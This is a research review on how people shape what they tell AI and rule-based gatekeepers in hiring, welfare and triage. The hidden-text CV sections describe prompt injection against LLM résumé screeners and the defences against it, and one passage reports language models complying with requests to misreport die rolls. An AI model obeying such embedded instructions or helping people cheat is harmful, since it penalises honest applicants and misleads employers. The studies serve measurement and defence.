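The four positions depend partly on different assumptions about how much applicants shape what they tell the gatekeeper and how well they guess what it rewards. Experiments and government records give some evidence on both.

### What people assume about machines

Most applicants never see a gatekeeper's rule, so they start from their general beliefs about machines. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

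In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would judge how they approached an unspecified task. On a seven-point scale, they rated their approach as 6.00 for analytical thinking if the judge was an AI and 5.59 if it was a person. In another study, 1,789 people actually applied to join an exclusive pool of research participants. They ranked four analytical and four intuitive qualities by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical qualities could add up to anything from 10, if they took the top four places, to 26, if they took the bottom four. The median total was 16 for people judged by an algorithm and 18, the midpoint, for people judged by a person.

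People seem to emphasize their analytical qualities to AI because they believe AI gives those qualities the most weight, as the effect changes when the belief does. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition, those people ranked their analytical qualities slightly lower than people facing a human judge did. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision after an AI assessment weakened the effect but did not remove it, so some of it can be expected even when an AI gatekeeper only advises.

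People also shape what they say for human judges. In another study, participants who described themselves with no assessor in mind averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale. Those expecting a human averaged 5.60, and those expecting an AI averaged 5.85. The researchers calculated that 27% of participants would get a hypothetical job requiring a score above 6 only if an AI assessed them.

No employer used that cut-off, and the result depends on the cut-off being fixed. An employer that interviewed the ten highest scorers would see different people only if some applicants adjusted more than others. The effect was stronger among younger people in a representative American sample, which is some evidence that they do. Knowledge of AI and experience applying for jobs made no detectable difference.

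The evidence from real job applicants is weaker. Among 1,421 people who took a recruitment company's game-based tests, those who suspected an algorithm was judging them reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

Beliefs about the judge can also change the work people hand in. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs. They told each person that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade the captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. A caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar.

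People writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions than people writing for a human, averaging 251 characters against 229, and spent less time on them. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for the other group. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign that someone used an outside tool, such as a chatbot.

Whether the captions written for ChatGPT were worse depends on how much credit they get for length. ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption out of 9. ChatGPT gave the captions written for it an average of 6.05, against 6.32 for the others. The students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, by 5.07 to 4.97. But when the researchers controlled for length, the captions written for ChatGPT scored lower with both ChatGPT and the students.

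Almog and colleagues suspect that participants expected human graders to prefer something short and polished. If so, they were wrong, since an extra 100 characters raised the grades students gave by about one point and the grades ChatGPT gave by only half a point.

### Whether people lie more to machines

Describing yourself as analytical need not be dishonest. To measure outright lying, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked students to toss a coin ten times at home and paid them two Swiss francs for every success they reported. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but about half of all tosses should succeed. If a group reports a share *p* of successes, and nobody lies to their own disadvantage, then

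share of failed tosses reported as successes = 2*p* − 1.

Students lied on 7.6% of their failed tosses when they reported to a person on a voice call, and on 23.4% when they filled in an online form. The rate was 20.2% with an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices, so hearing a human voice did little on its own to reduce lying.

Students seem to have worried about looking dishonest to another person. By chance, 5.5% of them should have had eight or more successes, but 8.4% claimed that many when reporting to a person and 20.9% when reporting to a machine. In a second experiment, where students could choose between the call and the form, those who had reported more successes in an earlier round were more likely to choose the form.

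These experiments, which began in 2013, used machines much simpler than a modern AI gatekeeper. Biener and Waeber found a similar pattern with a chatbot. People were least honest when reporting to a chatbot that could not show agency, roughly the ability to act on its own judgement, and most honest when reporting to a human who could show it.

Caring less about a machine's opinion could also make people more open with it, for instance about drinking or debts. The coin-tossing experiments can't test this, because the students had nothing embarrassing to admit and could only gain by lying.

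They also had no risk of getting caught. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) added checks and penalties in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*. In their experiment, 170 students each drew a numbered card in private and reported the number. One student in each session then won €15 times the number they reported. Unknown to the students, nearly all the cards were 2s, so the researchers could identify the lies.

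Higher reports were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. A winner who had drawn a 2 but claimed a 6 had a 40% chance of a penalty, which cut the prize to €15. Lying still paid €60 on average, compared with €30 for telling the truth. Some students read these rules before reporting. Others learned only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check their report and whether to reduce the prize.

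| Who checked | Rules for checking | Honest | Smaller lie | Claimed a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Published | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine | Published | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Human | Hidden | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Machine | Hidden | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

Students who knew the rules behaved much the same whether a human or a machine applied them, but nearly half of those who didn't know the machine's rules claimed the maximum. Secrecy most clearly increased the size of the lies, since the share of students who lied at all did not differ significantly between the groups.

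Protte and Mir Djawadi had expected that hiding the rules might lead to all-or-nothing behaviour. People who can't estimate the risk don't know that small lies are safer, so they may as well claim the maximum. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only about 40 students. Still, the result supports telling applicants how checks work, at least if the checks are strict enough to make large lies risky.

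### What happened when officials learned a formula

People who know the exact rule can aim for the cut-off, and so can anyone who fills in their forms. In the 1990s, Colombia began interviewing poorer households and giving each family a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Local governments ran the interviews and processed the answers. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas.

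Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to local officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more families scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. National household surveys, which did not affect anyone's benefits, showed no such gap.

Much of the manipulation seems to have come from officials. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose families had given answers nearly identical to those of another family in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% had scores below 47, and 91% had their interviews after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. Neighbours copying each other's answers are unlikely to account for so many matching scores.

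Local politicians also had a motive, because extending benefits to more families could win votes. The gap at the cut-off was larger in municipalities where elections for mayor were more closely contested. Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, which suggests that the people responsible usually changed the answers to get the score they wanted, rather than changing the score directly.

Households may have cheated too, but Camacho and Conover report only anecdotes of families hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. Colombia's case therefore shows what can happen when officials know the formula, but it is much weaker evidence of how applicants behave.

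### Learning from a first decision

The evidence of manipulation is better in the country of Georgia, where families could learn from their first result. Georgia pays cash benefits according to a score based on a family's income, possessions and circumstances. Payments fall in steps as the score rises, with an especially large drop at 65,000. A family that thinks its score is wrong can ask for another interview after a year.

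McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, found nothing unusual around the eligibility cut-off of 65,000 in the first round of scores. Families either didn't know about the cut-off or couldn't aim for it. After they got their results, about 10% of those just below the cut-off asked for another interview, compared with about 30% of those just above it. By the final round, families' scores had bunched just below 65,000. The frequency of interviews initiated by the agency didn't jump at the cut-off.

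Families just above the line have the most to gain from correcting a genuine mistake as well as from cheating, so asking for another interview doesn't prove they cheated. The changes in their answers are more informative. Families who asked for a second interview became much less likely to report owning livestock, but their reports of land and housing, which are harder to move or misreport, did not change. Some may have sold their animals and others may have hidden them, but the records don't show which.

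The families who responded to the cut-off were more rural and somewhat poorer than others with similar scores. McConnell and Millán-Quijano conclude that need drove much of the manipulation. They estimate that the manipulation added at least 25% to initial spending on the households they studied. The findings give some support both to people who want the rule to account for gaming and to those who think gaming can be a response to real need.

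A Georgian family had to wait a year to try again, whereas a patient might be able to redo an online triage form within minutes. Faster feedback makes it easier to work out which answer changed the result.

Applicants can also learn from other people. Goergen and colleagues cite reports of classes that teach job candidates how to get past AI hiring filters. There is more theory than evidence about learning from peers. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites several models in which people who can't see a rule imitate others. Copying is easier for people whose friends have already succeeded.

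### Asking an AI assistant

An AI assistant could narrow this gap by advising people who have no experienced friends to ask. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as advisers in five settings, including hiring, loans and public assistance, with 1,000 simulated applicants in each. The models knew which features an applicant could change, such as education or income, but not how the decision rule weighted them. They told each applicant how to divide their effort. The paper compared the results with those of applicants who knew the rule and weighed effort against benefit, as the standard theory assumes.

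In hiring, GPT-5's advice raised applicants' scores by an average of 0.312 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.273 for applicants who knew the rule. The advice could raise scores more because the informed applicants stopped when more effort was no longer worthwhile, while the models sometimes recommended going past that point. Much of the advice was to learn more computer skills, which made the simulated applicants better qualified as well as raising their scores.

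In lending, GPT-5's advice raised scores by only 0.002, compared with 0.095 for applicants who knew the lending rule. Those applicants would have put most of their effort into taking out more property loans. GPT-5 instead gave common-sense advice, such as reducing debts, using less credit and earning more, which works well only when the rule rewards such steps.

The results for public assistance are more worrying. All three models directed most of the effort towards lowering the applicant's income, and two of them slightly outperformed the standard theory. Xie and colleagues count the fall in income as a real improvement in qualification, although a claimant who honestly followed this advice would become poorer. The simulation had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many people would follow the advice.

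Assistants can also make lying easier. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to specify what a simple program would report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them profit from a lie without spelling it out, about 15% chose complete accuracy.

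People were more honest when they wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die-roll task they asked for no more cheating from a language model than from a human. But when asked to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, while about half of the human agents refused, even though complying would have earned them more.

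The models complied less often in a similar exercise about declaring income for tax, but still more often than people did. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective safeguard. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants. The dial experiment also suggests a risk for tools that help people write applications, where a button marked "make my case stronger" could invite exaggeration from someone who would never type a false statement.

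### Whether secrecy protects a rule

Keeping a rule secret can reduce gaming. In the Kenyan phone experiment, the standard rule was more accurate when participants couldn't see it. But secrecy can backfire if people have learned something about earlier rules.

Suppose patients know from experience that the clinic's cut-off has been 7, and each can exaggerate by up to two points. The clinic raises the cut-off to just under 9 to allow for exaggeration. If it announces the change, patients with a true 7 or 8 will exaggerate enough to get in. If it keeps the change secret, they will think they already qualify and report honestly, and the clinic will turn them away.

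Shao and colleagues study this problem mathematically. Their gatekeeper judges people one at a time and updates its rule as it learns. If the rule is public, each person responds to the current version. If it is hidden, people respond to a weighted average of past versions, in which each version counts *γ* times as much as the next one, with *γ* between 0 and 1. They prove that in the worst case, hiding the rule can multiply the gatekeeper's mistakes by a factor of about

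1/(1 − *γ*).

When *γ* is 0.9, this factor is 10. People with such long memories adjust slowly. If they have a long history with the old rule, it takes seven rounds under a new rule before those rounds make up more than half of their estimate.

In other cases, the number of mistakes depends on how many kinds of applicant can make themselves look the same. The standard theory assumes that people who can't pass a public rule leave their features unchanged, so the gatekeeper sees their true features. If the rule is hidden, these people may change their features because they wrongly think it will help them pass. It is then harder to tell who the gatekeeper has misjudged, and the gatekeeper learns less from the mistake.

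These worst-case results assume that people know the past rules and that some rule would sort everyone correctly if people responded to it, so they don't show that secrecy usually does harm. The Kenyan participants, for example, had much less information. Secrecy is likely to work best when people have had little chance to learn about a rule, and to become less useful as they gain experience.

People who are unfamiliar with an AI gatekeeper's rule still shape their inputs, based on what they believe about machines. If an employer wants intuitive people but doesn't say so, the AI assessment effect may lead intuitive candidates to hide their intuition. Telling candidates what the job requires would correct this mistake, but it would also encourage less intuitive candidates to claim to be intuitive.

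Researchers have done little to measure which applicants guess hidden rules best. Goergen and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI adjusted their answers about as much as others, but this doesn't show whose adjustments were right. Access to the rule or to an earlier decision probably matters more than skill at guessing. Colombian officials learned the formula as part of their work, and Georgian families learned from a first decision. Someone applying for the first time has neither source of information, so a secret rule may put them at a disadvantage even if it reduces gaming overall.

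A gatekeeper can explain what it is looking for and how it checks claims, but choose at random which claims to check so that people can't predict them. In the card experiment, students who had read the rules knew the odds of a check but couldn't know whether their own card would be checked.

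## Hiring: whether shaped applications still tell employers anything

A cover letter tailored to a job advert used to take time to write, and capable, serious applicants were more willing to spend that time. So employers could learn something from the effort behind a letter as well as from its content. Language models can now write one in seconds. If every applicant can send a tailored letter, it may no longer help employers tell good applicants from bad ones.

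The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them. Human employers choose among the bids, which the site's software ranks mostly by reputation. An AI gatekeeper reading the same applications would face the same problem, because it too would have only the text to judge by.

### What employers paid for a tailored application

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. Each application consisted of a price and a short written proposal. To measure how well proposals fitted the adverts, the researchers had a language model answer nine questions about each one it graded, with a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for each answer. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the advert and understood the goal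 of the job. The other four concerned general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring marks counted double:

score = 18/28 × (2 × total tailoring marks + total general marks).

The resulting score runs from 0 to 18. If a proposal was almost identical to another by the same freelancer, the researchers set its tailoring marks to zero so that pasting earned no credit. In a small sample, the model's marks were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' marks were to each other.

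Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising the score by one standard deviation, about 3 points, improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. This was a substantial premium, since prices ranged from $30 to $250.

Employers had good reason to pay more for tailored proposals. The site's click records show how long each freelancer took between opening an advert and applying. People who took longer wrote more tailored proposals, even when the researchers compared proposals by the same person. Time spent also predicted good work. Among freelancers who got the job, each extra point on the tailoring score went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating. Much of that link disappeared once the researchers took time spent into account, which suggests that tailoring mattered largely as a sign of effort. The average application took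 only a minute and a half.

By spring 2024, a year after the site added its own AI writing tool, a one standard deviation rise in the score was worth about $15, down about two fifths. Scores had also spread out, so the value of a single point fell more, by almost two thirds.

Tailoring no longer predicted five-star work, although this finding is based on only 1,659 hired freelancers, compared with 8,185 in the earlier period. Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 points for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, and people who spent longer on them tended to score lower. But time spent predicted good work almost as well as before. Freelancers still differed in how much care they took, but employers could no longer see this from the proposals.

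This is a comparison over time, and other things changed too, such as, perhaps, how much employers care about skill. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, examined 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, a similar site, up to March 2026. They measured how well freelancers' profiles predicted who got work. In the job categories most exposed to AI, profiles became about 7.8% less important as a predictor relative to unexposed categories, while price became about 1.1% more important. The profiles included degrees, past jobs and client ratings, which are much harder to improve with a language model than a proposal.

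Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients now expect AI to make one freelancer's work more like another's. If so, the Freelancer.com premium fell partly because of weaker demand for ability, and only partly because clients distrust proposals. However, this explanation doesn't fit all of Galdin and Silbert's evidence. Time spent on an application still predicted five-star work, which it should not have done if differences between freelancers had stopped mattering.

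### A simulated market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from pre-ChatGPT data to estimate what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. Following Spence's reasoning about education, they assumed that more able freelancers put more effort into proposals because they find it easier. They could not observe ability directly, so they inferred it from the prices and effort that freelancers chose. They then removed the proposals from the model and calculated whom employers would hire from price and a few facts such as reputation and country.

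| Simulated outcome | Change from the market before ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| How often employers hire the ablest fifth | 19% less |
| How often employers hire the least able fifth | 14% more |
| Average pay | 5% lower |
| Freelancers' overall benefit from the market | 4% lower |
| Employers' overall benefit | Less than 1% higher |

Freelancers with more ability lose work partly because they tend to charge more, and price matters more when employers can't recognise ability. Reputation and the other visible facts don't help employers much, because they explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Freelancers who are both very able and very expensive do worst, and employers hire them 24% less often.

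Employers hardly suffer, since lower pay makes up for weaker hires. They may therefore have little reason to fix the problem, even though good freelancers are losing work. Freelancers as a group end up worse off, although they no longer spend time on proposals. In this market, unlike in the numerical example based on Spence, the signal seems to have been worth the effort for the people who sent it.

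These percentages show roughly how much could be at stake if proposals became worthless and nothing replaced them. They don't measure what AI did to Freelancer.com, because the simulation removes a signal that had kept more than half of its value in the real market and doesn't let employers respond with interviews or tests.

### How a minority of users can devalue everyone's letters

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the arrival of the site's writing tool in April 2023. They used 5.5 million applications for programming and marketing jobs over eight months, and measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the advert. Because the data come from the same website, the study is more a second look at one market than independent evidence about hiring. But it does show that the value of tailoring also declines when letters are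 scored by word overlap rather than by a language model.

Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. Cui and colleagues estimate that it also raised the chance that an employer would get in touch by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%, though this estimate is not statistically significant. The benefit of having access to the tool faded after two months, perhaps because employers had learned to recognise its letters. The best writers' letters improved 27% less than the worst writers' did.

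Only 17% of letters sent after the launch came from the tool. Even so, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 51%, and the link between tailoring and getting the job fell by 79%. Cui and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Employers can't see who used the tool, so they should mark down every letter by

the tool's boost × the chance that this letter's writer used it.

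Suppose that half of all applicants have the tool and that it adds 1 point to a letter's score. Ability and luck both average 0 and contribute equally to how much letters vary. Before the tool arrives, an employer who sees a letter scoring 2 should attribute half of the score to luck and estimate the writer's ability at 1. Afterwards, there is a 68% chance that the writer of such a letter had the tool, so the employer should subtract 0.68 before halving the score, which gives an estimate of 0.66. An applicant who wrote the letter unaided loses a third of the credit, as honest patients do when a clinic marks down everyone's pain score.

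On Freelancer.com, employers relied more on review scores, which the tool couldn't improve, when deciding whom to reply to. The link between a freelancer's review score and getting a reply grew about 5% stronger, though the link with getting the job did not change. Relying on reviews makes it harder for newcomers to get started. In the period after ChatGPT's release, 84% of the freelancers in Galdin and Silbert's data had not yet won a job on the site.

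Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. This is consistent with the simulation, in which the hiring rate falls by only 1.5% even with no signal at all. Employers can fill just as many jobs with less able people, and the number of completed projects is a poor measure of how good the work was. AI may also have helped freelancers do the work itself, which would hide the effects of worse selection.

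### When AI could make applications more informative

In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill describes a model, developed with two co-authors, in which AI can make job applications more or less informative. The effect depends on the covariance between applicants' ability without AI and how much AI improves their applications. Applications become more informative if the ablest applicants improve most, and less informative if the least able do.

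Suppose an able applicant writes a letter worth 8 points and a less able one writes a letter worth 4. If AI adds 1 point to the first letter and 4 to the second, the scores become 9 and 8, and a slightly careless reader could easily rank them in the wrong order. If AI instead adds 3 points to the first and 1 to the second, the scores become 11 and 5, which makes the applicants easier to tell apart, so the employer should ask everyone to use AI.

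Cowgill thinks the second case is realistic for some kinds of work. A trained artist who knows how to describe a picture may get far better results from an image generator than a novice. Cowgill also suggests that AI often appears to help weak applicants most because the task leaves strong applicants little room to improve. A good applicant's cover letter may already be about as good as a cover letter can be. On a task with more room for improvement, strong applicants could use AI to pull further ahead.

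The evidence so far suggests that AI blurs the differences between applicants' cover letters. Siddiq and Zhang report that an experiment by Cowgill and co-authors found that AI narrowed the gap between people with more and less expertise and made screening less accurate. On Freelancer.com, too, weaker writers gained the most from the AI tool.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardised parts of the letter that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

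What counts as an accurate judgement of an applicant depends on the job. In Cowgill's model, the employer wants to know what people can do without AI. If the successful applicant will use AI every day, a letter written with it may be a fair sample of the work. Such a letter is misleading mainly when the job requires knowledge or judgement that the applicant doesn't have without help.

### Hidden text in CVs

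Some applicants try to influence screening software directly by adding text to a CV that a program can extract but a human reader is unlikely to see. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such text in about 1% of 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Over 90% of the CVs with hidden text contained added qualifications, most often lists of skills, rather than the instructions to AI models that security researchers have mostly worried about.

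Applicants were hiding text in CVs before language models screened them. In the part of the data that goes back to 2019, the share of CVs with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023. These early cases were probably attempts to get past keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about attacks on AI systems caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall, but they could not test either idea.

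The 1% figure could be too high or too low. The researchers estimate that about 14% of the CVs their main detector flagged were false alarms, often caused by harmless design features. They also checked 100 CVs that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample of that size could easily miss a problem that affects one or two CVs in every hundred, so the true share could be noticeably higher than 1%.

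Even if some of the hidden qualifications are true, hiding them is harder to defend than rewording a CV in the employer's vocabulary, because the person best placed to question them doesn't see them.

### What happens when many applicants manipulate

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether hidden text gets anyone an interview. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related manipulation in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They asked two language models to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job, and added to some CVs either a line of praise or an instruction to favour the candidate. Neither addition contained any new qualification.

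When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one CV had the addition, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked that candidate about four places higher on average, whether the added text was praise or an instruction. GPT-4o-mini ranked the candidate only 0.6 places higher with praise, but 2.4 places higher with an instruction. The gains shrank as more candidates manipulated their CVs, and were close to zero once about eight in ten did so.

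Arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Suppose the ten candidates are equally good and manipulation always works, so those who use it take the top places in random order. If *k* candidates manipulate, each gains (10 − *k*)/2 places on average, and each honest candidate loses *k*/2.

| Candidates who manipulate | Average gain for each of them | Average loss for each honest candidate |
|---|---|---|
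| 1 | 4.5 places | 0.5 places |
| 5 | 2.5 places | 2.5 places |
| 8 | 1 place | 4 places |
| 9 | 0.5 places | 4.5 places |
| 10 | None | No honest candidates remain |

The gains vanish because the manipulators compete with one another. The remaining honest candidates still lose more as manipulation spreads, which gives them a growing reason to manipulate too, although Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on them.

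In another version of the experiment, five candidates had ten years' experience and five had only five. When one of the less experienced candidates added an instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up 6.5 places on average. Only four other candidates had as little experience, so the candidate must also have passed at least 2.5 better-qualified people on average. GPT-4o-mini moved the candidate up 2.6 places on average.

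If about 1% of real CVs contain hidden text, an applicant who adds it will usually be the only one in a group of ten to do so, and Baxi and colleagues found the largest gains in that situation. But the gains may differ in size in real hiring. They tested two older models on a single job, using hidden praise and instructions, while real applicants mostly add qualifications. A false qualification could be more effective than praise because it looks like the evidence the employer asked for.

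### Comparing what people see with what software reads

Employers can limit the effect of instructions embedded in CVs by telling the screening model to treat everything in a CV as evidence and ignore any commands. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that keeping CV content separate from instructions cut compliance with embedded requests from about 96% to under 6%. This can't solve the more common problem of hidden qualifications, because they contain no command for the model to ignore.

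General-purpose detectors are unreliable at finding qualifications hidden in CVs. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. Two found seven cases or fewer. The third found 87, but over 99% of the CVs it flagged had no hidden text.

A better method is to compare the text that software extracts with the page a person sees. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that do this. The cheaper one uses simple rules to find text a reader would probably miss, then asks a language model whether it looks like deliberate manipulation. It costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV, and about 86% of its alarms are correct. The other has a model compare images of the pages with the extracted text. About 93% of its alarms are correct, but it costs over a hundred times as much.

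An employer that automatically rejected everyone the cheaper detector flagged would therefore be wrong about one time in seven. Ignoring the hidden text and judging the applicant on the visible CV would be fairer. Hidden text would then bring no advantage, and an applicant whose template caused a false alarm would lose nothing.

### Why detecting AI writing can backfire

Employers might also try to restore the value of cover letters by penalising those that look AI-written. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) explains why this could increase the use of AI. In its model, each writer decides how much of the work to give to AI and how much to edit the result. A detector measures a single feature of the text, such as its use of stock phrases, and penalises the writer if there is too much of it.

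Suppose an applicant can write a letter alone or have AI write it. The AI letter has slightly better content but more stock phrases, which make it worse to read. A detector would flag either letter unless the applicant edits it, and the penalty for being flagged is large enough that they will edit whichever one they send.

| | Writes alone | Uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the content | 5 | 6 |
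| Harm from stock phrases | 1 | 4 |
| Effort of writing | 1 | 0 |
| **Net value without a detector** | **3** | **2** |
| Effort of removing the stock phrases | 3 | 4.5 |
| **Net value with a detector** | **1** | **1.5** |

When there is no detector, the applicant writes alone because the AI letter has too many stock phrases. A detector means the applicant has to remove those phrases whether or not AI wrote the letter, so the main drawback of using AI disappears. A larger penalty would not change this, because the applicant already avoids the penalty.

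A detector can also make writing worse. If it flags only mostly AI-written text, and editing is a lot of work, some people will use AI less. They may then miss good arguments the AI would have supplied, and this loss can outweigh the benefit of fewer stock phrases.

Neither effect is inevitable. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a detector never increases the use of AI if writers can't evade it by editing, or if the feature it penalises makes writing better. Their model is deliberately simple and isn't specifically about hiring. It also assumes that writers know the detector's exact threshold, while an applicant who doesn't know it might edit too much or stop using AI altogether.

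There is some evidence that people adapt. Jagadeesan and colleagues examined the words whose frequency changed most in computer science abstracts. Far more of the style words among them rose and then fell in popularity between 2022 and 2025 than in earlier periods. Writers may have dropped the words that made them sound like AI, though newer models may also have used those words less.

Detection is a poor remedy for employers because they want to know about ability, and the absence of stock phrases is weak evidence of it. Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite evidence that detectors can misclassify the work of non-native English writers, so penalising flagged letters would mark down some honest applicants for their style.

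Employers may still be able to see some effort in letters written with AI. On Freelancer.com, applicants sent more than three quarters of the letters from the site's AI tool within a minute of generating them. Cui and colleagues found that the same person's chance of getting a job was 0.31 percentage points higher when they spent an extra 3.5 minutes editing. The average chance was 0.6%. People may edit more when a job suits them, so this doesn't prove that editing caused the increase. But if employers can recognise careful editing, it could give them some of the information they used to get from tailoring.

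### Moving to interviews and work tests

Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers invest in screening that applicants can't game with AI, or hire people for short trials and learn from their work. A trial tests ability more directly than a cover letter does, and it lets newcomers earn the reviews they lack. Trials suit freelance work better than permanent jobs, because few people can leave a salaried job for a week to try another.

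Employers have difficulty choosing whom to test. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and employers seriously considered only about 17 of them. An employer that interviews five people still chooses them by their letters, so if the letters no longer help identify good applicants, it may interview the wrong people. One answer is to give every applicant a short test before reading anything they have written about themselves.

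A take-home test has the same weakness as a letter if AI can complete it well for anyone. It must leave room for a skilled person to do visibly better than a novice with the same tools. In the interview with Cowgill, Fradkin gives a take-home data analysis as an example of a test with a very high ceiling. A supervised test avoids undisclosed help but takes more of the employer's time. Applicants still shape what they say in interviews, especially if an AI conducts them, since people describe themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them.

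### Results that would settle the dispute

The Freelancer.com studies could measure the quality of work only for the applicants employers hired. Researchers could test the value of tailored letters more directly by paying a random sample of applicants to do the same job and having independent experts grade the results without seeing the applications. This would show whether applicants with more tailored letters still do better work, and so whether employers should keep reading the letters as a guide to ability.

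Another experiment could hide the letters from a random half of employers. Both groups would see the same prices, reviews and work histories. If employers who read the letters hired no better people than those who didn't, the letters would be adding nothing. The experiment would also test whether reviews had replaced the information that letters used to carry, which can't be learned by counting filled jobs.

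Researchers could separate distrust of letters from falling demand for skill by giving employers supervised test results for some applicants. If employers paid a large premium for good test results but little for tailored letters, they would still want ability but doubt that letters revealed it. If they paid little for either, Siddiq and Zhang's explanation would look stronger.

To answer Cowgill's question, researchers would need to have the same people write a cover letter and complete a more open-ended task, each with and without AI. Employers could then rank them on each version, and the researchers could compare the rankings with a supervised test of ability. If the rankings were more accurate when everyone used AI, it would have made the applications more informative. For hidden text, researchers still need to test current screening systems with invented applicants, adding hidden qualifications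 to some applications and recording how many places the honest applicants lose.

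## Medical triage: whether a language model can weigh what patients report

A triage tool that doubts an honest report may leave someone at home during a heart attack, while an employer that doubts an honest application may lose a good candidate, who can still apply elsewhere. A triage tool also has less evidence to check, because a job candidate has references and past work, but only the patient knows how much their chest hurts.

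### Exaggerating and playing down

Some patients exaggerate their symptoms to see a doctor sooner, while others play them down to avoid being sent to an emergency department.

Jones, Tredinnick-Rowe and colleagues (2022), in *Use and usability of GP online services*, interviewed 32 staff and 18 patients at seven practices in south-west England. The practices used eConsult, an online form for contacting a general practitioner (GP). Patients said they had changed their answers to complete the form and get an appointment. If the answers suggest an emergency, the form tells the patient to phone 999 and stops. One patient said you then have to go back and lie. A manager at another practice said some people in a lot of pain wouldn't admit it, because they didn't want an ambulance or a referral to the NHS's 111 phone line.

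Some of these patients were probably right that their problem wasn't an emergency. Healthwatch Bristol's *People's experiences of using eConsult in Bristol* (2026) collected the views of 26 people. Some said that the form had wrongly treated their problem as an emergency, so they had to start again and try other options. They corrected the form's mistake, but they also learned which answers to avoid. Someone who is having an emergency but doesn't believe it can learn the same thing. The warnings may be key to patient safety, as eConsult told Jones and colleagues, but every false alarm gives patients a reason to hide the symptoms the form screens for.

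*Choreographing Triage* (Brenman, Spitters and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of exaggeration, based on about 600 hours of observation in three English practices. Patients said they had learned to use phrases such as "severe mental illness" or "complex patient" to get an urgent appointment or a particular type of consultation. One patient ignored the form's questions and filled every box with capital letters demanding to see someone. Doctors in turn grew wary of taking shocking descriptions at face value. When a message described vomiting blood in graphic detail, one doctor took it as a test of whether anyone would call back. The doctor may have been right, but vomiting blood can be life-threatening.

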